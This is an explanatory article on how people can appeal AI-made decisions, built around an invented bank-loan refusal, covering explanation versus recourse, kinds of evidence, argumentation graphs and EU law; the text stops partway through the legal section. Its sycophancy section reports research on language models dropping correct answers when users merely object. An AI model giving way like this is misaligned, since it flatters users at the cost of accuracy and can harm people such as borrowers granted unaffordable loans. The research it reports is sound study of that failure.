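# How an AI system should support appeals against its own decisions

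## What happens when someone appeals a decision made by AI

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, a platform removes a post, or a school decides that a student cheated in an exam. An appeal is a request to review such a decision and change it if it is wrong. The person who appeals is the appellant, and whoever decides the appeal is the reviewer. The reviewer is usually a human, though some designs use an AI system. Researchers say a decision system has contestability if the people it affects can challenge its decisions with a real chance of changing them.

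AI systems are increasingly involved in appeals as well as decisions. The system that refused a loan may also write the explanation, prepare the file for the reviewer or reassess the application. It then has to deal with criticism of its own output, and there is no general agreement on how much of the appeal work an organisation should give it.

### A refused loan

In an invented example, Marta applies to her bank for a loan. She earns 3,000 euros a month, and the bank's file lists 1,500 euros a month in payments on existing debts, or 50 percent of her income. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent. Its AI system reads the file, applies the policy and sends a refusal. But the file still includes 450 euros a month for a car loan that Marta finished paying off in the spring, so her payments are actually 35 percent of her income.

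*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026), an essay in the newsletter AI Accountability Review, divides such a challenge into six steps. The first is the discovery of harm, which for Marta happens the day the letter arrives. Second, she may ask for an explanation, and the system responds that her payments come to 50 percent of her income and the limit is 40 percent. Third, she considers whether a challenge is worth making. She compares the explanation with other evidence, such as her own bank statements or published documentation of the system, and notices the car loan. Fourth, she makes her argument and attaches the car lender's closing statement. Fifth, the system may reply that the refusal was proper because the limit is part of the bank's responsible lending policy and protects customers from debt they cannot afford. Sixth, someone settles the argument, and either the refusal stands or something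 changes.

The explanation step depends on which records the bank kept. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, notes that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded. If Marta's bank had stored only "affordability: fail", she would have had nothing to compare with her own papers. The bank may not even have the details. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis of European law by Piernot and Ana Jankov, notes that the duty to explain a decision often falls on an organisation that lacks the necessary evidence.

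Diakopoulos calls the six steps idealised and cites research on dozens of real cases in which the process was long and untidy. Operators of AI systems denied responsibility, played down the harm, closed channels of communication, withheld information or delayed.

### Explanation, justification and recourse

The bank gave Marta both an explanation and a justification. An explanation describes how a decision was made and which facts it was based on. Here, it is the statement that her payments are 50 percent of her income, against a limit of 40 percent. A justification gives reasons why the decision is right, drawn from a law, a policy or a principle, as the passage about responsible lending does.

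An explanation can be very detailed and still justify nothing. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give the example of a model that scores loan applicants between 0 and 1 for the risk that they will not repay. A common technique splits one applicant's score into contributions. The average score is 0.4, a low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job takes off 0.1:

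0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

The total is above the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses the application. The applicant now knows which facts weighed most, but the calculation doesn't justify the threshold or prove that the two defaults happened.

Each part can be challenged in a different way. Marta challenges the explanation on the facts by arguing that the debt figure is wrong. Even if the figure were correct, she could still argue about norms, for instance that a fair lending rule requires the bank to consider her unbroken repayment record alongside the ratio, and that this rule overrides the bank's own policy. A clerk with access to the credit file can settle the dispute about facts, but the dispute about norms needs someone with the authority to set the policy aside.

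The reply should also address the specific challenge. If the system answers Marta's closing statement with a paragraph on responsible lending, it may give a sound justification of the bank's policy, but it doesn't address her point that her 35 percent falls within that policy. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller et al., 2022), a review of research on contestability, reports the view that a challenge requires both the "how" and the "why" of a decision, as well as an exchange of arguments about the particular case.

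Many organisations instead offer advice on how to get a different result next time, which researchers call recourse. Marta's letter might end with "Reduce your monthly payments by 300 euros and apply again." Recourse assumes the decision was correct, whereas an appeal starts from the possibility that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) draws this distinction and formally defines a wrong decision. Marta already meets the limit, so if she follows the advice, she will needlessly hurry to pay off debts she can comfortably afford.

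Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse and appeals require different information. They examine counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ to change the decision. Several are usually true of the same decision. The bank would have approved Marta if her payments had been 300 euros lower, and also if her income had been 3,750 euros. Recourse depends on facts a person can change, while the grounds for an appeal are often facts she can't, such as race or age. In one of their examples, a rejected job applicant, Kenji, would have been hired with one more year of experience, and also if he were white. If the employer mentions only the experience, the explanation is true but omits Kenji's best ground for an appeal.

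They also distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review, because it shows a serious possibility of error, from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. Marta's closing statement clearly meets the first standard, but the bank might reasonably want the car lender to confirm it before lending her money.

### Three jobs for the system

In an appeal like Marta's, a bank could use its AI system to explain the refusal, help a human reviewer, or decide again. Each use involves a different conflict of interest.

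The bank controls what the system discloses when it explains a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them, and Huang and Grote note that an exposed error can reduce trust in an institution or bring liability claims. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports research in which explaining how the AI reaches decisions raised trust in AI-assisted court rulings and lowered people's intention to appeal an unfavourable one. Fewer appeals are a good result when the ruling is right, but a bank that wants to avoid the expense of appeals has a reason to offer explanations even when its decision is wrong.

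Help from the system can compromise a reviewer's independence. If the system condenses Marta's file into half a page, repeats the figure of 1,500 euros and leaves out the closing statement, the reviewer will confirm the refusal in good faith. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, discusses a September 2026 report by a UK parliamentary committee, which argued that a person reviewing an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. It is hard to keep a reviewer both informed and independent, because the quickest way to inform them is to let the system write the summary.

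When the system decides again, it reviews its own work. People object to this even when the decider is human. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite psychological research in which people saw an appeal to the same decision maker as less fair than an appeal to a new one. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law (the law that governs decisions by public bodies), raises the more basic question of whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. An ordinary scoring program would, because it gives the same 50 percent every time it runs on the same file. A second run helps Marta only if the bank first corrects the data or changes the rule or the program.

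### How a language model sees its earlier answer

Some AI systems are less predictable than that because they run on language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. Further training turns it into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and follows instructions. Suppose Marta's bank uses such a model to read files and write decisions.

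When Marta objects, the model typically receives her file, the refusal and her objection together, and generates what comes next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's documentation for developers who build on Claude, explains that by default the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request, with each message labeled as the user's or the assistant's. (Anthropic is also testing a version in which it stores the conversation itself for a short time.) The model does not remember refusing Marta the way a loan officer would, and it "sees" its earlier answer only in the sense that the answer is part of the text it receives.

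The label may be wrong. Anthropic says developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so a refusal labeled as the model's own may have come from another system or a person. A bank can also leave out the refusal and submit Marta's file in a fresh context, a new conversation in which the model does not see that it made the decision under review. Researchers use both methods to test whether merely seeing an earlier answer changes the next one.

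### Two ways to go wrong

The model may defend a wrong answer by restating the policy and overlooking the closing statement, which leaves Marta without her loan. It may also abandon a right answer. For example, a second applicant, Jonas, might have debts that really do take up half his income, and write back only that this cannot be right. If the model apologises and approves the loan, Jonas ends up with debt he may not be able to repay.

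Giving way like this is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It seems to appear with the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from versions trained only to predict text, but present in every version with later training.

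Making the model less likely to change its decisions may lead it to refuse Marta again as well as Jonas. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with the same bare challenge, which ended in "Are you sure?". By adjusting one model's internal activity, Lee cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero. The share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, and overall accuracy did not improve.

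The same thing can happen when the user supplies information as well as pressure. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that filters the input before the model answers. It reduced how often one model followed unsupported claims from 24.5 to 9.3 percent of cases, but also reduced how often the model took up new information from 50.5 to 31.3 percent. A method that gave supplied text more weight raised uptake slightly, to 53.8 percent, but the model then followed unsupported claims in 42.6 percent of cases. Training can produce the same imbalance. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion lost much of their ability to accept correct answers from others, while training models only to accept persuasion made them worse at resisting it.

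The trade-off can be reduced, however. Lee got the lopsided result above from a model that had to answer at once. When the limit on its reply was raised from 96 to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), the same model corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong answers, up from 12.3 percent, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8.4 to 13.6 percent. Lee and colleagues also had the model first separate the pressure in a message from the information, and then changed the weight of each. The model followed unsupported claims less often, with the rate falling to 6.0 percent, and used information more often, with the rate rising to 60.2 percent. These were fairly small models answering quiz questions, so the percentages don't predict how a bank's system would perform.

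Lee also worked out when a bare challenge does more good than harm. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

and it is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). With the rates for long replies, 43.2 and 13.6 percent, the break-even point is about 76 percent. The model began at 66 percent and gained 5.7 points. Had it begun at 90 percent with the same two rates, it would have lost about 8. For a bank, the figure that counts is accuracy among the refusals that people appeal, which may well be lower than accuracy among all refusals. If even those are mostly right, a model that reconsiders whenever someone objects will do more damage than good, unless it can tell Marta's closing statement from Jonas's bare insistence.

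### Whether the system should referee

Diakopoulos sees a challenge as a dispute about both facts and norms, which AI systems "can't (and shouldn't)" referee. The system is one party to the argument throughout the six steps, so a bank that also lets it decide the outcome keeps both roles for itself. Diakopoulos also emphasizes power, which courts, political bodies and the press can use in different ways to make an operator explain itself and to end a dispute. A chat window run by the bank gives Marta no such power, even where the law grants her a right to appeal.

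The case for letting AI systems help with appeals is mostly practical. Automated systems make so many decisions that sending every appeal to the courts would overwhelm them, as Lyons and colleagues point out, and people tend to regard slow and expensive procedures as unfair. They also describe a study of social media users who complained that they had no clear instructions for appealing, received no reply and could not reach a human being. A prompt automated reply might have been an improvement. But Lyons and colleagues warn that appealing directly through an AI system's interface could itself seem unfair, because it is unfamiliar and lacks a human touch.

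Alfrink and colleagues describe an arrangement that keeps some of the speed without having the system review its own decisions. A second automated system, outside the organisation that made the decision, checks the result, and a human reviewer can take over if the two disagree. This would work quite well for Marta's factual complaint if the second system could check the car lender's records and did not just copy the bank's file. It would do little for her argument that a fair lending rule overrides the bank's policy, because two systems that both apply the 40 percent limit will agree, and no human will review the case unless Marta can request it herself.

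## What kinds of evidence can show that a decision was wrong

Two systems that apply the same 40 percent limit will agree about Marta, but their agreement doesn't show whether the bank was right to refuse her. Showing that the refusal was wrong requires a standard and evidence that the refusal didn't meet it. Freiesleben and colleagues take the standard from the decision maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. An appellant who shows that a decision doesn't serve the institution's aim doesn't have to persuade it to adopt new values.

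### Three standards for one decision

Suppose Marta's bank drops its fixed limit and uses a model that estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. The bank lends if the estimate is above 0.70. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about such an applicant, writing 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

- the normatively correct decision: d⋆ = y
- the epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise
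- the actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, x is the true facts the bank considers, such as income and debts, and p(x) is the true probability that a person with those facts repays. The threshold τ is 0.70. In the last line, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability and x̃ is what the bank has on file, and either can be wrong.

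The normatively correct decision is the one the bank would make if it could see the future. Since it can't, it accepts some risk of error and sets the threshold to match. The epistemically correct decision is the best one anyone could make from the available facts at that level of risk. If 80 of 100 people with the same facts would repay, the epistemically correct decision is to approve all of them, even though it is normatively wrong for the 20 who wouldn't.

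In lending, the normative standard is hard to use because an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid it. A student accused of cheating on an essay can offer more direct evidence, such as dated drafts, because the accusation is about something that has already happened or not.

From these definitions Freiesleben and colleagues build four levels of contestability, which run here from the strongest grounds for an appeal to the weakest.

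| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person: she would have repaid | Important facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The true facts and the bank's own threshold support a different decision | Wrong data in the file, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | A counterfactual explanation or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
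| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case, perhaps without changing any decision | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

The lower two levels are weak evidence because almost every model is wrong about somebody. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an epistemically wrong decision implies a wrong decision somewhere nearby, which implies a wrong estimate. But the proof assumes an accurate file, and these implications can fail without one. The bank's model could be perfect for everyone like Marta, and the refusal would still be wrong because the bank gave the model the wrong debts.

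### What an explanation can reveal

Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common explanation methods and argue that when an explanation conflicts with a rule of thumb about how such decisions ought to work, the conflict proves only an error somewhere near the person's case, even if the rule is right. Many researchers have hoped that people could use such conflicts as evidence for appeals.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received the other decision. A rule of thumb called continuity holds that very similar people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues used 1,000 German credit records to train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Something is clearly wrong if asking for 38 marks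 more turns a refusal into an approval, but the mistake could be the approval, in which case the bank should refuse both requests.

In a slight variation on one of their counterexamples, a single number x between 0 and 1 describes each applicant, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it rises to a peak in the middle and then falls. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused. An applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved, although the true probability is only 0.26. The counterfactual shows that the model is wrong to approve the applicant at 0.26, but it doesn't give the applicant at 0.20 grounds to claim a loan.

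LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the person's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sign of each weight shows whether increasing that input raises or lowers the estimate for similar files. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight, suggesting that asking for a larger loan raised the estimated chance of repayment. This conflicts with common sense, but it proves even less than the counterfactual does. In the one-number example, the model's estimate decreases as the number rises from 0.50 to 0.70, while the true probability increases, so LIME would show a weight with the wrong sign. Yet the model correctly approves everyone in that range. LIME is also an approximation, so the conflict counts as evidence only if the weighted sum fits the model closely enough.

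An anchor is a short rule for which nearby cases that meet it almost always get the same decision. In a second, simpler tree, one anchor was a certain category of checking account together with a loan of more than 31 months. The tree refused all 83 training records that met both conditions. A person might object with a rule about reasons, for example that applicants with good savings should get loans this long. Ten of the 83 records also met a rule of this kind. If the rule is sound, the model is wrong about those ten people, who may not include the person appealing.

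In the German example, Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let the first tree grow until it fitted the noise in its data. It was right 68 percent of the time, when approving everybody would have been right 70 percent of the time. From all the refused applicants, they then picked the one with the closest counterfactual. These choices made strange behaviour easy to find, so we can't use the example to estimate how often a bank's actual model would behave that way, though the argument doesn't depend on how often it happens.

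The argument about anchors has a gap. If a sound rule establishes that people with certain facts should get the loan, and Marta has those facts, then the refusal contradicts the rule and is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this only because their applicant has a value of 0.55, while the rule covers values below 0.5. A counterfactual could also be enough if someone could confirm that the neighbouring approval was right. In both cases, however, most of the proof comes from outside the explanation, and rules this firm are rare. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that even a very high salary may not justify a loan to someone with large debts.

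### What explanations are still good for

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards, the lower of which is for starting a review. The 38 marks would easily meet that standard, since any competent reviewer would want to know what had happened.

They are nevertheless pessimistic about counterfactuals, mainly because a person may not receive the useful ones. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. If the explanation gives the ratio she would have needed, she can calculate her own and discover the error, but an explanation that mentions her savings instead won't help her find it. Showing her the bank's record would take less effort and would always let her find the error.

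Discrimination is harder still to find this way. Huang and Grote imagine a hiring model for which "if you were white" and "if you were a man" would each leave a rejection unchanged, but "if you were a white man" would lead to an interview. Someone therefore has to test combinations of changes as well as single changes, which means three tests for two yes-or-no characteristics and 31 for five.

Their best case for counterfactuals concerns a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun. The explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he were not vegan. This pattern is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual leads him to the medical record that might prove the prediction wrong, though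 it doesn't prove this itself. Helping a person work out which evidence to look for seems the most realistic role for an explanation in an appeal.

### Wrong data in the file

Marta has already found evidence that the bank used the wrong figure for her debt payments. Suppose the model gives her a score of 0.58 when it uses debt payments of 50 percent of her income, and 0.76 when it uses the true 35 percent. The correction raises her score above the threshold of 0.70, so the refusal is epistemically wrong. If the corrected score had been 0.68, the bank should still fix its records, but the mistake would not have changed the outcome.

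Freiesleben and colleagues show in a theorem that the original decision was wrong if the model is right, the person proves the true input values, and those values produce a different decision. A bank can hardly reject the assumption that the model is right, even if it may look strong, without casting doubt on every other decision it makes with the same model.

To supply this evidence, the bank has to keep the exact values the model used and tell the person what they were. These include data the bank gathered elsewhere, such as court records, which may belong to a different person with the same name. The bank also has to let the person run the model on corrected values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. It should keep the version of the model that made the decision, because otherwise a change in the result might come from an update and not from the correction.

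What-if access is risky because someone who can ask enough questions can reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Huang and Grote therefore propose a limited number of queries, chosen by the appellant with help from a case worker who knows the field and the model. Marta needs only one query, but someone who suspects discrimination might use all of theirs without finding evidence of it, even if there is some to find.

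### Equally good models that disagree

Jonas can't use Marta's argument, because his file is accurate and his debts do take up half his income. But suppose the bank's model gave him 0.69, just below the threshold. He could reasonably ask whether an equally good model would have approved him.

Training a model involves many choices. Some are deliberate, such as the type of model. Others follow convention or are simply arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that starts off the random steps in training. Different choices can produce models that perform almost equally well overall but disagree about particular people. This is predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues define the group to compare as models that come from the same selection process and the same data and meet the same performance standard. Imagine that the bank trains five of these, including the one it used, and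 runs Jonas's file through each:

0.66, 0.69, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75

Two refuse him and three approve him. If refusing Jonas is the epistemically correct decision, three of the five models get him wrong. If approving him is correct, two of them do. Nobody knows which is true, but in either case at least 40 percent of these models are mistaken about him. The general rule takes the smaller of the two shares:

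min(3/5, 2/5) = 0.4

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with accurate data, the probability that a model drawn from this process decides the case wrongly is at least as high as the smaller share. A small sample of models tends to underestimate that share. If exactly half of all the models the bank could have trained would refuse Jonas, the smaller share among five random ones would average only about 0.31.

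They count predictive multiplicity as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, but it is much weaker than Marta's closing statement. It shows that the bank's procedure is unreliable for Jonas, but it doesn't show that he should have the loan. The models might also disagree just as much about an applicant whom the bank approved on a score of 0.72, but that applicant has no reason to appeal. If the bank reversed every appealed refusal on which its models disagree, it would in effect lower its threshold for people who complain. It could instead average the five models for every applicant, which would give Jonas 0.712 and a loan, or send all close cases to a human reviewer before deciding.

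But agreement among the models proves little. Five models that learned from the same flawed records may all make the same mistake, and the bound will then be zero.

This evidence takes the most work to provide. The bank must keep its training data and code, a list of the choices it could have made, and the performance standard, and must then train additional models that also meet its fairness requirements. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the bank should draw these models at random and without regard to the individual's data. Otherwise, the bank could look at Jonas's file and easily find five models that refuse him.

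### Facts the model never considered

Jonas might also have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. The bank's model doesn't include future employment, so its estimate of 0.69 may be correct for the facts it uses. If the true probability of repayment is 0.78 given those facts and the contract, the contract is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. They appeal to an old principle in the philosophy of knowledge that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

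The bank has no model that includes the contract, so it can't calculate the 0.78. Jonas has to explain why the new job makes him more likely to repay, and the two sides may end up negotiating. A language model could read the contract, unlike a scoring program with fixed inputs. But if the bank has never recorded such contracts, it can't use past loans to check the language model's estimate of how much a contract should count.

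Freiesleben and colleagues support the principle with a theorem that additional evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if a model makes the best possible use of its evidence. They state the theorem for any threshold, but it is guaranteed to hold only at 0.5. If 100 applicants look identical and 72 of them would repay, a bank with a threshold of 0.70 approves them all and makes 28 wrong decisions. If a new fact then divides them into two groups of 50, with repayment rates of 78 and 66 percent, the bank approves the first group and refuses the second. The first group includes 11 people who won't repay and the second includes 33 who would, so the bank makes 44 wrong decisions.

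The new fact still helps the bank by the bank's own standard. A threshold of 0.70 implies that an unpaid loan is 7/3 times as bad as a missed good customer. With those weights, the total weighted loss falls from 28 × 7 = 196, for 28 unpaid loans, to 11 × 7 + 33 × 3 = 176, for 11 unpaid loans and 33 missed good customers. There is still a case for considering all the evidence, but the benefit depends on how the decision maker chose to weigh the two errors, and more applicants may be wrongly refused.

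In an appeal, unlike in the theorem, the applicant also chooses which evidence to submit. Jonas will send the contract if it helps him and keep quiet about an impending divorce. A reviewer who considers only the volunteered facts will be too generous on average, and should ask what else has changed. Even so, accepting new facts takes far fewer resources than training extra models. The bank needs a way for people to submit documents, a list of the facts its model already uses, and a reviewer who can weigh what is missing. Freiesleben and colleagues consider accepting new facts most important when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person, and they argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence.

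### Challenges to the rule itself

Using any of this evidence means accepting the bank's aim and its threshold. Someone might instead argue that 0.70 is too strict, or that a school should not punish students for using generative AI at all. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such challenges but set them aside, along with discrimination. That omission is substantial because, if the records reflect past discrimination, a refusal can be epistemically correct in their sense and still be unjust. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) starts from this problem and treats fairness partly as a person's right to obtain information about a decision and use it to seek redress if the decision proves discriminatory.

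Explanations are more powerful when a person objects to the grounds of a decision than when they dispute its accuracy. Huang and Grote argue that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to contest a rejection. The person is objecting that the decision depends on race, so it doesn't matter whether the model's prediction was accurate. Often, though, more evidence is needed. They discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs because of personality tests. A counterfactual could show that better test results would have led to an interview, but Behm would also have had to show that his results reflected the disorder and that the disorder had little bearing on the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help show the latter.

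A person has to know that a rule exists before they can challenge it. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender that requires continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave might be told only that "career breaks" were an important factor. If the applicant could see the rules themselves, they could argue that treating parental leave as a gap in employment is biased. Marta's record can be corrected without changing the model, but here the lender would have to add an exception to the rule, which would also help later applicants.

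### Arguments that a person can attack

Some researchers have tried to build systems whose reasons people can challenge in this way. Aler Tubella (2020) proposed combining rules with established software engineering methods so that people could contest the decisions of opaque systems. In 2021, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer presented Algocate, an interactive tool that uses explicit norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. In Marta's case, the norms might include the bank's debt limit and the fair lending rule that gives weight to an unbroken repayment record. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to apply, because someone has to write out all the relevant norms in formal logic and rank the strength of the arguments.

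Language models can do much of the work of writing arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a language model write one short argument for a claim and one against it. In a larger version, the model also wrote arguments for and against each of those. In both versions, the model gave every argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it was. The arguments form a graph in which they support or attack the claim or one another, and a fixed formula calculates the claim's final strength. The system labels the claim "true" if its strength is above 0.5.

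Their main formula is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their base scores, and works towards the claim. If several arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ attack the same point, their combined force is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

and supporters combine in the same way. If there are none, the force is 0. Let b be the base score of the argument under consideration, A the force of its attackers and S the force of its supporters. Its final strength is

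b − b(A − S) if A is larger, b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is larger, and b if they are equal.

Take the claim "the bank should lend to Marta" and start it at a neutral 0.5. Her unbroken repayment record supports it with a strength of 0.6. The argument that debt payments take up half her income attacks it with 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the claim falls to

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

and the bank refuses. Marta then adds a rebuttal, the closing statement for the car loan, with a strength of 0.7. It attacks the argument about her debts and reduces it to

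0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24

Her repayment record is now stronger by 0.36, and the claim rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68

so the bank approves the loan. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, see this ability to carry a person's correction through the whole graph as a central advantage. They also want every argument to link to the passage it came from. In Marta's graph, the argument about her debts would lead straight to the line in the file that lists the car loan.

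Freedman and colleagues prove that, in DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on Marta's side or adding a new one can never lower the strength of her claim. But it may not raise it. If one attacking argument has a strength of exactly 1, the combined attack is also 1, so rebutting the other attacking arguments changes nothing. *ARGORA* (2026), a related system, keeps all base scores strictly between 0 and 1, partly because extreme scores can make the result insensitive to the other arguments.

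Repetition also easily distorts the formula's result. Suppose the language model makes the point about Marta's debts twice, in different words, and each version scores 0.8. Their combined force is 0.96, so before she objects her claim stands at 0.32 instead of 0.40. If her rebuttal attaches to only one version, that version's strength falls to 0.24 while the other stays at 0.8, and their combined force is 0.848. Her claim then rises only to about 0.38 and the bank still refuses, so she would have to find and rebut every version of the same mistake.

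### Whether the arguments made the decision

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) notes that DF-QuAD always gives the same result once the scores and the graph are fixed, so in that sense the displayed arguments determine the verdict. This improves on an ordinary written explanation, which may give reasons other than the ones that produced the model's answer. But the improvement depends on the bank using the graph to decide. If a scoring program refuses Marta and a language model draws up a graph afterwards, the graph may be a reasonable justification in the sense used by Tajouri and colleagues, but it does not explain how the refusal came about.

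The experiments by Freedman and colleagues also suggest that the arguments account for only part of the system's accuracy. They tested models on true-or-false claims from three sets, including one on medicine. In one version every claim started at a neutral 0.5, as Marta's did, so the verdict depended on the arguments alone. In another, the language model first scored the claim itself. On the medical claims, GPT-4o, the largest model they tested, was right 85 percent of the time when it answered directly. With a single argument on each side, it was right 83 percent of the time if it had scored the claim first, but only 74 percent from a neutral start. Across all models and sets, the neutral start was worse in 21 of 22 such comparisons. The arguments were evidently not good enough to replace the model's initial opinion, and an appellant can't rebut an opinion that appears only as a number.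 These models were from 2024, so newer ones may write better arguments.

One could test the same thing in a bank by checking whether the displayed weights predict the decisions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a suitable calculation for choices between two options. A model rates how decisive each difference between the options is. Each rating counts as positive or negative depending on which option the difference favours, and the sign of the total predicts the choice. If a bank's system kept choosing against its displayed weights, appellants would waste their time arguing about them.

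### Who sets the scores

Marta's appeal depended on the 0.7 score for her closing statement, though any score above 0.25 would have turned the refusal into an approval. Whoever sets that score effectively decides the appeal, and in many of these systems the language model that wrote the arguments also scores them. This is true of the system by Freedman and colleagues and of the reference version in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), though the paper suggests that a separate model could do the scoring. It also warns that its scores serve only for comparison and are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that such arguments are right 80 percent of the time.

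Letting the appellant set the scores would not settle whether the decision was wrong. Freedman and colleagues show a user correcting a wrong verdict by lowering an attacking argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning was faulty. The formula would have changed the verdict in the same way for a user who was wrong. If Jonas could enter "this cannot be right" as a rebuttal and rate it at 0.7, he would get his loan as easily as Marta. A graph shows which argument or score changed the verdict, but someone still has to judge whether the change was justified.

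The formula for calculating an argument's strength also matters. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, an argument that nothing supports or attacks has a final strength between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score. Even a worthless argument therefore keeps a strength of 0.50 until a reviewer removes it, and removing an argument can have more effect than modestly changing its score. Marta would need to know this before deciding whether to ask for a lower score or for deletion.

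Researchers know little about how people would cope with such systems. Vasileiou and colleagues note that current tests don't cover exchanges over several turns, and that inspecting and correcting the arguments might take longer than working without the system. They also cite evidence that language models handle separate argument tasks well but do worse when one task depends on the result of another.

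To settle the facts in Marta's case, the language model could draft the graph and a clerk could check the closing statement with the car lender. If the statement is genuine, the argument about her debts is false, not just weaker, so the clerk should set the rebuttal to 1, which reduces the attack to 0 and raises her claim to 0.80. Her argument about the fair lending rule should still go to someone with authority over the policy, because scoring the two sides of that dispute means deciding what the policy should be.

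## What laws and AI developers' own rules require

Whether Marta can reach someone with authority over the bank's policy depends partly on where she lives. In the European Union, the right to challenge an automated decision applies mainly when no human really made it. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 also covers decisions that software only influenced, and it describes in more detail what a reviewer must look at.

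### Decisions that no human made

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved judging someone's behaviour. An EU directive of 1995 turned this into a more general right. Since 2018 the rule has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

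Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so the refusal Marta received should qualify if no human took part in it.

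A bank can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "confirm" on every result. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition. On that reading, a company breaks the law if it makes a decision the article covers without a valid exception, even if the person never complains.

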